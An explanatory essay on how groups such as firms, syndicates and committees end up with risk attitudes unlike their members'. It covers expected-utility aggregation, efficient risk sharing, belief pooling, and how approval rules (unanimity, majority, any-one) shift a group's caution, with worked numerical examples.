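# How Collective Decision Systems Acquire Risk Attitudes No Member Holds

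## What it means for a group to have a risk attitude

A collective decision system turns the choices of several decision makers into one decision. Committees, company boards, firms and markets are examples. The system's decisions can be riskier or more cautious than those its members would make on their own.

*Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) provides the material for an example of a group that accepts more risk than its members would. An investor with $600,000 puts $10,000 into a company worth $10 billion, and so owns a millionth of it. The investor would almost certainly refuse a coin toss that pays $1 million or costs $500,000, because a loss would take most of what they have. If the company takes the same toss, the investor stands to gain a dollar or lose fifty cents, and has little reason to object. A company whose owners are all in this position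 can therefore accept a gamble that none of them would take alone.

Smith also gives an example of a firm that is more cautious than its owners. Three shareholders have traded shares until each holds the amount they want at the going price. All three would prefer the firm to take an even chance of $5 million or nothing over a sure $2 million. But the gamble would sell for only $1.80 million on the market, so a firm that picks the option with the higher market price takes the sure $2 million.

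### Measuring a risk attitude

A risk attitude is how much expected gain a decision maker will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. Expected gain is the average payoff weighted by probability, so an even chance of $1,000 or nothing has an expected gain of $500. A person who would trade that gamble for a sure $400 is risk averse. One who would refuse to trade it for less than $600 is risk seeking, and one who is indifferent between the gamble and a sure $500 is risk neutral.

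The standard way to describe these differences is expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is, and a utility curve plots that number against money. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that a risk-averse person's curve flattens as money increases, meaning that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. A risk-seeking person's curve steepens, and a risk-neutral person's is a straight line.

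Suppose a decision maker's utility from gaining x dollars is u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1000). Gaining nothing has a utility of 0 and gaining $1,000 has a utility of 0.632, so an even chance of the two has an expected utility of 0.316. A sure gain of about $380 has the same utility, and this amount is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble's expected value is $500, so the decision maker would give up as much as $120 of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty.

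The 1,000 in the formula is the person's risk tolerance, which is the inverse of absolute risk aversion (formally −u′/u″, the slope of the curve divided by the rate at which it flattens). It is measured in money, and people with a higher tolerance accept risk more readily. With a tolerance of $10,000 instead of $1,000, the same gamble is worth about $488. Smith relays a quick test from the decision analyst Howard, in which a person's risk tolerance is roughly the sum r that makes them indifferent between walking away and taking an even chance of winning r or losing half of r.

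In the laboratory, experimenters usually measure risk attitudes by presenting a list of bets whose odds or prizes change step by step and noting where a subject switches from the safer bet to the riskier one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports one set of such studies in which 56–81% of participants were risk averse, 13–29% risk neutral and 6–15% risk seeking. A group of ordinary people that sought risk would therefore need an explanation.

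Stefánsson recounts a result by the economist Matthew Rabin which suggests that risk tolerance measured on small bets is a poor guide to large ones. Suppose someone who maximizes expected utility would refuse an even bet to win $105 or lose $100, however rich they were. They must then also refuse an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum at all, which hardly anybody would do. A fair comparison between a group and its members therefore has to use the same gamble at the same scale.

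### Reading an attitude off a group

A committee makes choices about risk even though it has no feelings about it, and economists usually take a utility curve to describe only choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility on some curve. Stefánsson stresses the "as if" because the numbers need not correspond to anything the chooser recognizes. The proof doesn't require the chooser to be a single person, so it also applies to a committee whose preferences meet the conditions.

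Some philosophers object that the utility curve leaves out a real part of human psychology. Two people might value every pound equally and still disagree about an even bet of £100, because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory characterizes all rational preferences. Insofar as the objection is about feelings, it has much less force against groups, because a group has no temperament.

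In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) calculate the utility at which a single person would approve a project as often as the group does. They convert each member's utility for the project into a probability of approving it, then combine these probabilities using the organization's decision rule. If the group approves with probability s, the equivalent individual utility is log(s/(1 − s)). Suppose two members each have a utility of 0, which gives each a 50% chance of approving the project. If both must approve and their errors are independent, the project passes 25% of the time, and the pair behaves like one person with a utility of about −1.1.

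They then apply the recovered curve to an even bet of winning or losing 10. The two members have straight-line utilities, so each values the bet at zero. The organization's curve makes the bet equivalent to a sure loss of 2.5 when both members must approve and to a sure gain of 4.4 when either can approve.

Csaszar and Eklund derive the curve behind these two figures from how the pair would treat projects with one definite payoff, then use it to weigh the outcomes of a gamble. This assumes that the pair decides on both in the same way, as any group must for an attitude inferred from one kind of decision to apply to another. If the two members voted on the bet itself, each would treat it like a sure zero, because both are risk neutral. The pair would then approve the bet exactly as often as a sure zero, and there would be no gap.

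Some groups do not have a complete risk attitude. Smith has to assume that a firm can rank any two gambles, and points out that requiring shareholders to agree unanimously would leave many pairs unranked.

### What can differ between members and group

The obvious basis for a group's risk attitude is its members' tastes for risk, but these can differ. In Smith's example, three shareholders each own a third of a firm. They would like the firm to value an even chance of $5 million or nothing at $1.994 million, $2.202 million and $2.184 million respectively, all below the expected value of $2.5 million. Because the three figures differ, any figure the firm uses will match at most one shareholder's preference.

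Beliefs about the odds can matter just as much. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is also at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, his expected utility is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. If the group averages their beliefs and utilities, it gives each man an even chance of winning and assigns the duel a utility of −2 whoever wins, so it refuses.

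Neither man's taste for risk has changed, though an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the group is more cautious than either of them. Pooling their beliefs has removed overconfidence that could not have been justified in both men at once. Gilboa and colleagues use the case to argue against an unrestricted Pareto principle, the rule that if every member prefers one option to another, the group should too. They would keep the rule only for choices where the members agree about the odds. This seems right, and it means that a group is not necessarily making a mistake when it overrules its members' unanimous preference.

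The stakes that each member bears are a third source of difference. In Smith's example, a shareholder with $10,000 in a $10 billion company has a risk tolerance of $100,000. Since this person bears only a millionth of any gain or loss, they would like the company to act with a tolerance a million times larger, or $100 billion. Such a company is much bolder than the shareholder would be if they faced the whole gamble alone, but exactly as bold as the shareholder wants it to be. Reports of a gap between a group and its members can mean either comparison, and the two can give opposite answers.

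Finally, a group may have options that no member has. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) studies syndicates, groups that take a gamble jointly and divide the proceeds among their members. Three oil companies considering a joint lease purchase can choose how to split the costs and revenues as well as whether to buy, while a company acting alone can choose only whether to buy.

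### Three claims that are easy to confuse

To say that a group's risk attitude differs from its members' is ambiguous. Often it means only that the group departs from their average. According to *Choice Shifts in Groups*, by Eliaz, Ray and Razin, a finding of this sort by James Stoner in 1961 is what research on choice shifts, the differences between what people choose alone and what they support or decide in a group, grew out of. But a departure from the average can be unremarkable, because the group may simply have adopted one member's attitude. Smith's three owners value the gamble at $2.127 million on average. A firm that valued it at $2.202 million, as one of them does, would be bolder than that average without holding a new attitude. A committee with a dominant chair could depart from its average in the same way.

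A stronger claim is that the group lies outside its members' whole range, more cautious than the most cautious of them or bolder than the boldest. Smith shows that this cannot happen if shares are fixed, everyone agrees on the odds, and the firm obeys the Pareto principle. Under these conditions, if every owner would have the firm value a gamble below some sum, the firm must value it below that sum, and the same holds for values above a sum. The firm's certainty equivalent therefore stays between the lowest and the highest that its owners would choose for it.

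That result helps diagnose why a group lies outside the range. Either one of the conditions has failed, or the group is being compared with members who would bear the whole gamble alone. The Pareto principle fails in the firm that follows market prices. After trading, its owners want the gamble valued at between $2.146 million and $2.148 million, but its market price is $1.80 million. Smith argues that the price is lower because it reflects what the next slice of a gamble is worth to people who already hold some of it, and leaves out the benefit of the holding as a whole. For small gambles, the market price implies only half the risk tolerance of a firm whose owners share the risk efficiently.

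A group can also show a pattern of choice that no member shows. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a couple deciding on a holiday. One spouse wants tennis in the Bahamas, the other wants shopping in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip. The couple therefore rejects both trips, but might well agree to toss a coin to choose between them. No individual who maximizes expected utility could reject both trips and accept the coin toss, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two trips' utilities, which is lower than the utility of staying home if each trip's is.

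The couple have opposed tastes, but Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that something similar happens in syndicates of risk-averse people who care only about money and agree on the odds. For almost any starting wealth, there are pairs of gambles that the syndicate would reject individually, however the members shared the gains and losses, but would accept as a lottery between the two. The exceptions are groups in which every member's risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth with the same slope.

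Inconsistency is another such pattern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) considers three people who each choose consistently among options x, y and z. If they rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, from best to worst, an analyst who treats them as one "representative agent" sees that agent pick x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. If the options are three investments of differing risk, no utility curve fits those choices, so it makes little sense to ask how risk averse the group is.

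A group strictly has a risk attitude that no member holds only if its attitude falls outside the range of its members' attitudes or follows a pattern that none of theirs does. Finding such a group would not show how often this happens in practice. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, tested pairs of people for a well-known violation of expected utility theory, in which a preference between two gambles reverses when the chance of winning each one shrinks by the same factor. The pairs' agreed choices were inconsistent in a very similar way to individuals' choices.

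### Changing the decision or changing minds

A group's decision can differ from its members' private choices even when no one has changed their mind. This is a procedural effect, as with the two members who each approve half of all projects but as a pair approve only a quarter. Communication effects occur when members hear what others prefer and why, and revise their own views. Those revised views can persist after the meeting, while a procedural effect lasts only as long as the group uses the procedure.

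Experimenters can try to separate the two by collecting private choices first, applying the group's rule to them, and comparing the result with what the group decides after talking. They can also ask members again in private afterwards. Zajonc et al. describe an early attempt, from 1968, to explain shifts towards risk without assuming any change in individual risk preferences. Its subjects predicted which of two events would occur on each of 360 trials.

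Reconstructing a group's decision on paper from its members' private choices has a weakness. Eliaz and colleagues show that a person who is indifferent between a risky and a safe option when alone may strictly prefer to vote for one of them in a group. A member's vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome, so voting presents a different gamble from choosing alone. Members' votes can therefore differ from their private choices even if nobody has spoken and their tastes have not changed. The reconstruction would wrongly count this difference as an effect of communication. To detect it, an experiment needs a further condition in which members vote as a group without talking.

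Procedures, discussion and advice can each amplify (widen) or dampen (narrow) the gap between a group's choice and what its members would choose alone. Csaszar and Eklund use these words more narrowly, for what a decision rule does to positive and negative utilities. Suppose that every member of a committee values a gamble at $380 and that the committee's decisions imply a value of $300. A new voting rule that lowers the committee's figure to $250 amplifies the gap, and one that raises it to $350 dampens it. A rule that raises the figure to $500 also amplifies the gap, from $80 to $120, although the committee goes from being more cautious than its members to being bolder. Where members disagree, one also has to specify whether the gap is measured from their average or from the nearest end of their range.

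## Averaging preferences and sharing stakes

Much of the theory of group risk attitudes starts from a theorem in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem concerns a group in which every member maximizes expected utility, the group does too, and everyone uses the same probabilities. If the group also obeys the Pareto principle, its utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

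If two gambles give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, and so the group must be too, provided the Pareto principle covers indifference as well as preference. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two gambles, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and the group's is halfway between its own two. With a biased coin, each is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, possibly plus a constant.

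The theorem does not specify the weights. Multiplying all of one member's utilities by ten does not change that member's choices, but it multiplies their influence on the sum by ten. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

Some critics reject the theorem's premises. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) recounts a fairness objection by the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to whichever of two people receives it. With equal weights, giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it both score 1. A group that prefers the coin toss because it is fairer doesn't maximize expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

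### One outcome for everyone

The simplest use of the theorem is a group whose members all face the same outcome, such as colleagues who will each receive the same bonus if a project succeeds. If each member i has utility u_i(x) and weight λ_i, the group's utility is the sum of the terms λ_i u_i(x). Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, and working it out for the sum gives

r(x) = Σ w_i(x) r_i(x), where w_i(x) = λ_i u_i′(x) / Σ_j λ_j u_j′(x).

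The weights w_i are positive and add up to one, so the group's risk aversion is a weighted average of its members' and always falls within their range. Adding a member who is more cautious than the group makes the group more cautious.

The group's risk aversion can still vary with wealth in a way that no member's does, because the weights on the members' attitudes change with wealth. Suppose two members have utility u = −e^(−rx)/r, where x is wealth in thousands of dollars and r is 1 for the first member and 3 for the second. Each member's absolute risk aversion is constant and equal to r. With equal weights on the two utilities, the group's coefficient is 2 at x = 0. At x = 1, the slopes of the two utility curves are 0.368 and 0.050, so the first member's attitude gets about seven times as much weight as the second's, and the group's coefficient falls to about 1.24.

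Suppose the group can take a 50–50 bet in which each member gains $400 or loses $250. The first member would accept it at any level of wealth, and the second would always refuse it. The group's risk aversion falls with wealth, although no member's does, so the group refuses the bet at x = 0 but accepts it once everyone has gained $1,000.

In this example, the group's coefficient also depends on how the members' utility functions are scaled. Dropping the division by r from both functions would not change either member's choices, but with equal weights it would raise the group's coefficient at x = 0 from 2 to 2.5.

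### Dividing the proceeds

The analysis changes when members split the outcome instead of each facing it in full. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, worked out how a syndicate behaves if it divides its gains and losses efficiently, meaning that no other division would make one member better off without making another worse off.

An efficient division maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities for each possible total. This requires the weighted slopes of their utility curves to be equal, since otherwise moving money from one member to another would raise the sum. Suppose each member has an exponential utility function with a constant risk tolerance τ_i, so that the slope at a personal payoff of y_i is e^(−y_i/τ_i). When the total rises by a dollar, the weighted slopes stay equal only if y_i/τ_i rises by the same amount for everyone. Each member must therefore take a fraction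 τ_i/T of the extra dollar, where T is the sum of all the tolerances. Every slope then shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/T), as it would for one person with a tolerance of T, so the syndicate acts like a single person whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances.

A gamble offers an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, so its expected value is $25. Each potential member has a tolerance of $100. The third column gives the certainty equivalent of the whole gamble.

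| Members sharing equally | Each member's stake | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | win $150 or lose $100 | −$39 |
| 2 | win $75 or lose $50 | −$12 |
| 3 | win $50 or lose $33 | −$0.30 |
| 4 | win $37.50 or lose $25 | +$5.80 |
| 10 | win $15 or lose $10 | +$17 |

One person would pay up to $39 to avoid this gamble. Three people sharing it would narrowly refuse, and four would accept, even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed. Halving a gamble halves its expected gain but cuts the cost of its risk to roughly a quarter, so splitting it among more people keeps the total expected gain the same while reducing the total cost of the risk.

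Even a cautious new member makes such a syndicate more willing to take risks. Someone with a tolerance of $300 and someone with a tolerance of $100 would each refuse this gamble alone. If the first takes three quarters of it and the second takes one quarter, their combined tolerance is $400 and they value it at $5.80, as the four equal members do. By contrast, when everyone faces the same outcome, a cautious new member makes the average preference more cautious.

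How the gamble is divided matters, though. If the same two people split it evenly, the bolder one values their half at about $6.00 and the more cautious one values theirs at about −$5.90. The cautious one would refuse unless the bolder one paid them nearly all of that $6.00. Equal shares, which many groups would find natural, can therefore eliminate most of the group's gain from sharing.

The four-person syndicate does nothing wrong by accepting the gamble, because each member values their quarter at about $1.44 and so is better off. That would change if all four stood to lose $100 each, or if part of the loss fell on outsiders who had no say.

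The members' other risks also matter. If each member held a quarter of four such gambles that always won or lost together, each would again face winning $150 or losing $100, which they value at −$39. If the four gambles were independent, as when a company runs many unrelated projects, each member would value their holdings at about $5.80. So a group that accepts gambles its members would refuse does not wrong them if they agree on the odds, bear all the losses among themselves, and still want their shares after accounting for their other risks.

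Efficient sharing also settles the disagreement among Smith's three shareholders, whose tolerances are $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million when the firm has gained or lost nothing. If each holds a third of the shares, each wants the firm's tolerance to be three times their own, or $6 million, $10 million and $9 million. If they instead hold about 24%, 40% and 36%, in proportion to their tolerances, all three want the firm's tolerance to be $8.33 million, the sum of their own, though they agree exactly only on small gambles.

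Efficient sharing does not necessarily make a group as bold as possible. When Smith's owners trade from equal to efficient shares, the highest value any owner would have the firm put on its $5 million gamble falls from $2.202 million to $2.148 million. This is because the more risk-tolerant owners end up with more of the gamble, so each of them wants a larger discount for its risk.

### Bolder than which member?

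Wilson's result goes beyond exponential utility. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, give the general version, in which a group's risk tolerance at any total wealth is the sum of its members' tolerances at the shares they would each receive. The group is therefore at least as tolerant as its most tolerant member would be with only their own share.

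Comparing the group with a single member who owned all its wealth is different, because most people become more risk tolerant as they grow richer. Economists often describe people by their relative risk aversion, which is wealth divided by risk tolerance. If it is constant, a person is willing to put the same fraction of their wealth at risk however rich they become. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversions of 1 and 3, their utilities get equal weight, and the utilities are scaled so that both curves have the same slope at $100,000. An efficient division of $200,000 then gives each person $100,000. Their risk tolerances are $100,000 and about $33,000, which add up to about $133,000, so the pair has a relative risk aversion of 1.5.

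If the pair has $1 million instead, the bolder person gets $800,000 and the other $200,000. Their combined tolerance is $867,000, and the pair's relative risk aversion is 1.15. The bolder person would have a tolerance of $1 million if they owned the whole sum, so here the pair is *more* cautious than one of its members would be. Hara and colleagues prove that when each member's relative risk aversion is constant but members differ, the group's relative risk aversion always falls as its total wealth rises, even though no member's does.

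Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, asked which ways of weighing members' interests make a household less risk averse than every one of its members. They looked for rules that also satisfy the Pareto principle and a further consistency condition. In their family of rules, only the one that chooses the division with the largest sum of the members' certainty equivalents never ranks a blend of two sure divisions below both divisions.

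This rule makes a household bold because the household could always hand the whole gamble to one member and leave the others with nothing at stake. The sum of certainty equivalents would then equal that member's own valuation. Since the household chooses the best division, it never values a gamble below what any member would if they faced it alone. *Inequality aversion and risk aversion* (2012) identifies this rule as the utilitarian one and shows that no other social welfare function yields a less risk-averse household.

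With exponential utility, adding up certainty equivalents gives the same answers as adding risk tolerances. In general, however, a household that adds up certainty equivalents does not maximize expected utility, as Smith points out for groups with fixed shares. A household's rule can guarantee that it is bolder than every member or that it maximizes expected utility, but usually not both.

A group can become less risk tolerant when one of its members becomes more tolerant. This cannot happen with exponential utility, because the group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. But *Collective risk aversion* (Jouini, Napp and Nocetti, 2013) shows that in a pair with constant relative risk aversion, making one member more tolerant can raise the pair's tolerance at some levels of total wealth and lower it at others.

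For example, suppose the bolder of the two people described above becomes less risk-averse, with relative risk aversion falling from 1 to 0.5, while the weights and the scaling stay the same. If the pair has $200,000, its risk tolerance rises from $133,000 to $233,000, but if it has $60,000, its tolerance falls from $27,600 to $25,500. The bolder person's utility curve is now less steep at low levels of wealth, so they lose less utility from having little money, and the efficient division cuts their share of the $60,000 from about $11,000 to about $3,000. The cautious person therefore holds more of the money, which outweighs the bolder person's greater willingness to take risks.

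### Gambles that a group accepts only by lottery

So far, each efficient group has acted like a single person, even if that person resembled no member. This is generally no longer true once the group can also renegotiate who gets what for each gamble it considers. The exceptions, which Pratt and Zeckhauser identify, are groups whose members' risk tolerances are linear functions of wealth, a + bw, with the same slope b. Economists call utility functions with such tolerances HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. If b is zero, tolerance is constant and utility is exponential. If b is 1, utility is logarithmic, and other positive values give power functions.

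When all the members have HARA utility with the same b, an efficient group divides every gamble in the same proportions, apart from fixed side payments, so it can decide whether to accept a gamble before settling who will get what. All other groups have to consider the two questions together, because which of two gambles is better for the group can depend on how it would divide them. As a result, such a group can be willing to accept a lottery between two gambles even though it would refuse either one. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this a "Horror", an acronym for a group that "Happily Okays Randomized Risks Over Rejects".

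Their example has two people, one with logarithmic utility, log(w), and the other with exponential utility, −e^(−w). The first person's tolerance equals their wealth and the second's is constant, so the slopes of tolerance with respect to wealth are 1 and 0. For illustration, wealth is measured in thousands of dollars, and the first person starts with $7,400 and the second with $680. Both must consent to any change from the status quo.

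Suppose someone offers them an even chance of gaining $50,000 or losing $7,100. Their utilities now total 1.495, and the best division of the gamble gives an expected total of 1.476, so any division would leave at least one of them worse off in expectation. They would therefore refuse the gamble. They would also refuse to give up $20 for nothing.

But they would accept a coin toss between the gamble and the $20 loss. If the coin lands on the loss, the first person covers the $20 and pays the second $680. If it lands on the gamble and they win, the first takes $47,000 and the second takes $3,000. If it lands on the gamble and they lose, the first loses $6,150 and the second loses $950. The first person values this arrangement as much as a sure gain of about $33, and the second values it as much as a sure gain of about $92.

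The coin toss helps because it gives the pair a better way to compensate the second person. The gamble suits the first person, whose risk tolerance grows with wealth and who can make good use of a large prize. The second benefits little more from $30,000 than from $3,000, so a larger share of the winnings is poor compensation for bearing part of the loss. With the coin toss, the gamble might not happen, and the second person would greatly value receiving $680 in that case.

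The agreement has to be binding. Once the coin has landed on the gamble, the second person would rather withdraw, and once it has landed on the loss, the first would rather not pay. A group that cannot hold its members to an agreement made in advance would therefore not show this pattern, however its members felt about risk.

Such pairs of options exist for almost any starting wealth, but that is little evidence of how often a real group will meet them. Pratt and Zeckhauser allow that people's preferences, or the procedures groups use, might make such behaviour rare. They also find that if no member would ever accept a package of two independent gambles after refusing each one separately, the group won't either, as long as it divides each gamble separately.

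A related anomaly can arise when a group faces a risk it cannot avoid. Many people invest less in risky assets when their income becomes less certain. *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing* (Suen, 2018) constructs a couple that does the opposite. If they invested alone, one partner, who has exponential utility, would ignore an added income risk, and the other would reduce their risky investment. When they share risks efficiently, an added income risk makes them raise their risky investment from 5.093 to 5.105. The increase is only about 0.2%, so an outside observer would have great trouble detecting it in this example.

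### When members disagree about the odds

Everything above assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. If they don't, Harsanyi's result has no straightforward extension. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) study groups that combine their members' beliefs into a group belief and their utilities into a group utility, then maximize the group's expected utility. They prove that if such a group must adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and must respect the Pareto principle, then its beliefs must be those of a single member. Philippe Mongin reached a similar impossibility result in 1995.

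The duel described earlier shows why better pooling of beliefs does not remove the impossibility. The men's average utility is the same whoever wins, so a group that weights them equally will refuse the duel whatever odds it uses. Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility with their restricted Pareto principle, under which the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

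Another approach keeps the Pareto principle but lets members bet with each other. Someone who thinks the group's gamble will succeed can take more of the gains in return for bearing more of the losses. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that if everyone has exponential utility, a group that makes these side bets efficiently still acts like one person. Its risk tolerance is again the sum of the members' tolerances. Its probabilities are a geometric average of theirs, weighted by each member's share of the total tolerance and rescaled to add up to one.

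Suppose one member has a risk tolerance of $100 and puts the chance of success at 40%, while another has a tolerance of $300 and puts it at 60%. Together they act as though the chance were about 55%, because the more risk-tolerant member's estimate gets three times the weight. *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2003) establishes a similar rule for efficient groups more generally, in which the group's pessimism is an average of its members' pessimism, weighted by risk tolerance. If risk-tolerant members also tend to be optimists, such a group will look bolder than its members' tolerances alone would suggest.

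This result doesn't contradict Hylland and Zeckhauser, because they require the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and here the group's beliefs also depend on the members' tastes for risk. But the result weakens the defence of a syndicate that accepts what its members would refuse. Two members who bet against each other can both expect to profit, although the bet only moves money between them. Their consent shows that each likes the bet, but at least one of them must have the odds wrong.

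Geometric averaging also has an advantage when new evidence arrives. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) considers groups that maximize expected utility and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Such groups must combine their members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically, given a minimal version of the Pareto principle and a continuity condition. If a group instead takes the arithmetic average of its members' probabilities, its final probabilities can depend on whether it averages before or after updating.

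Sometimes there are no agreed probabilities, and people differ in how much they dislike that. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) finds that, in a wide class of models that allow for such attitudes, aggregation is possible only if the group's preferences are neutral towards this kind of uncertainty. A group whose members all dislike unknown odds may therefore be unable to reflect that dislike in its choices and still satisfy the conditions for aggregation.

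### More cautious members, less cautious group

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proves that even when members agree on probabilities, a group that maximizes expected utility must always follow one member's risk preferences if it meets two conditions. The first is the Pareto principle. The second, which seems reasonable to expect of any group, is that it becomes more risk averse when all its members do. Which member it follows can depend only on how people rank sure outcomes, so no change in anyone's attitude to risk can make the group switch from one member to another.

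The difficulty is that, in Harsanyi's sum, the curvature of people's utility functions determines how the group treats both risk and inequality. Suppose two risk-neutral people each have utility equal to their money. With equal weights, the group cares only about the expected total. It prefers a sure outcome in which one person has $9 and the other has $1 to an even chance that both have $7 or both have $2, because the expected total is $10 in the first case and $9 in the second.

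Now suppose both become risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of their money. The sure outcome scores 3 + 1 = 4, and the gamble scores 4.06 on average. The group now chooses the gamble, although both members have become more cautious, because the gamble always gives them equal amounts.

Hayashi sees two options. One is to accept that people's attitudes to risk should affect how a group ranks outcomes that involve no risk. The other is to stop treating those attitudes as matters of taste that the group has to respect, which means giving up the Pareto principle in some cases.

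Fleurbaey and Zuber find much the same tension in judging the welfare of individuals. Two people may both prefer more money but differ in how much they dislike risk. If we judge them equally well off whenever they have the same amount of money, then if they hold identical gambles, they will end up equally well off whatever happens. It seems to follow that they are equally well off before the outcome is known, and so that their attitudes to risk never matter. We could avoid this by judging each person's situation by its certainty equivalent, as Chambers and Echenique's household does for its members. But then someone whose gamble pays more than another person's in every case can count as worse off merely because they dislike risk more.

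The problem is milder for a group that only has to rank total sums of money and can divide them as it likes. If the members have exponential utility and agree on the odds, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' risk tolerances, so the group becomes more cautious whenever all its members do.

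## Approval rules: who can say yes and who can say no

The groups described so far weigh their members' interests or share the proceeds of a gamble. In many real groups, each member instead says yes or no to a proposal, and a rule sets how many yeses it needs to pass. The choice of rule can make a group far bolder or far more cautious than its members, even if every member's judgment stays the same.

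Suppose three people each have a 40% chance of approving a risky project, independently of the others. If all three must approve, it passes 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. If any one of them can launch it, it is blocked only if all three reject it. That happens 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so the project passes 78.4% of the time. Under majority rule, it passes if all three approve or if exactly two do. Exactly two can approve in three ways, each with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%, so the total is 6.4% + 3 × 9.6% = 35.2%.

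In general, if a project needs k approvals from n members who each approve with probability p, it passes with probability

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j members out of n.

| Approvals needed | 3 members at 40% | 15 members at 40% | 3 members at 60% | 15 members at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.4% | 0.0001% | 21.6% | 0.05% |
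| Majority | 35.2% | 21.3% | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Any one | 78.4% | 99.95% | 93.6% | 99.9999% |

Majority rule favours neither approval nor rejection, but it makes a group more cautious than its members if they are cautious and bolder if they are bold. If each member independently has a 60% chance of approving a proposal, a majority approves it 64.8% of the time with three members and about 79% of the time with fifteen, because a larger group is less likely to have an unrepresentative majority by chance.

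Under an approval rule, a new member can move the group away from their own attitude to risk, whereas averaging members' utilities pulls the group towards it. Suppose reviewers decide independently and three of them each approve 40% of projects. If all must approve, adding a fourth reviewer, human or AI, who approves 90% lowers a project's chance of approval from 6.4% to 5.8%. If any one reviewer can launch a project, adding a fourth who approves only 10% raises the chance from 78.4% to 80.6%.

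It also matters what happens if the vote fails. Suppose a launch is already scheduled and all three people must agree to cancel it. If each independently has a 60% chance of opposing the launch, they cancel it 21.6% of the time and it goes ahead 78.4% of the time, just as if any one of them could order it. A unanimity rule protects the status quo, so it makes a group cautious only if the status quo is the safer option.

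### Rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones

Whether approval should be hard or easy to get depends on the mistakes reviewers make. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a hierarchy, where a project needs every reviewer's approval, with a polyarchy, where any one reviewer's approval is enough. Suppose there are two reviewers, and each independently approves a project with probability p. A hierarchy accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy accepts it if the first reviewer approves, or if the first rejects it and the second approves, which gives p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

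Sah and Stiglitz had whole economies in mind as well as firms. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), an early version of an article they published in 1986, they point out that if one firm in a market rejects an idea, another may still take it up, whereas an idea that a single central agency rejects goes unused. This applies to both profitable and unprofitable ideas.

Reviewers can reject a good project (a Type I or omission error) or accept a bad one (a Type II or commission error). Suppose each reviewer approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, independently of the other. A two-person hierarchy, where both must approve, accepts 49% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones. A two-person polyarchy, where either can approve, accepts 91% and 36%. If there are 50 projects of each kind, and each good one gains $1 million while each bad one loses $1 million, the expected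 profit is $22.5 million for the hierarchy and $27.5 million for the polyarchy. If each bad project loses $2 million instead, the expected profits fall to $20.5 million and $9.5 million.

The two structures differ only over projects that split the reviewers, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 21 good projects and 16 bad ones. Accepting all 37 gains $5 million if a bad project loses $1 million, and loses $11 million if it loses $2 million. More generally, let α be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good project, x₂ the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a reviewer approves each kind. The polyarchy does better if

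α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂).

When good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, this condition becomes p₁ + p₂ < 1, which means that a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The better rule is therefore the one that offsets the reviewers' strictness or leniency. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were more plausible. Their judgment would not apply to projects whose failure could ruin the organization, because x₂ would then be very large.

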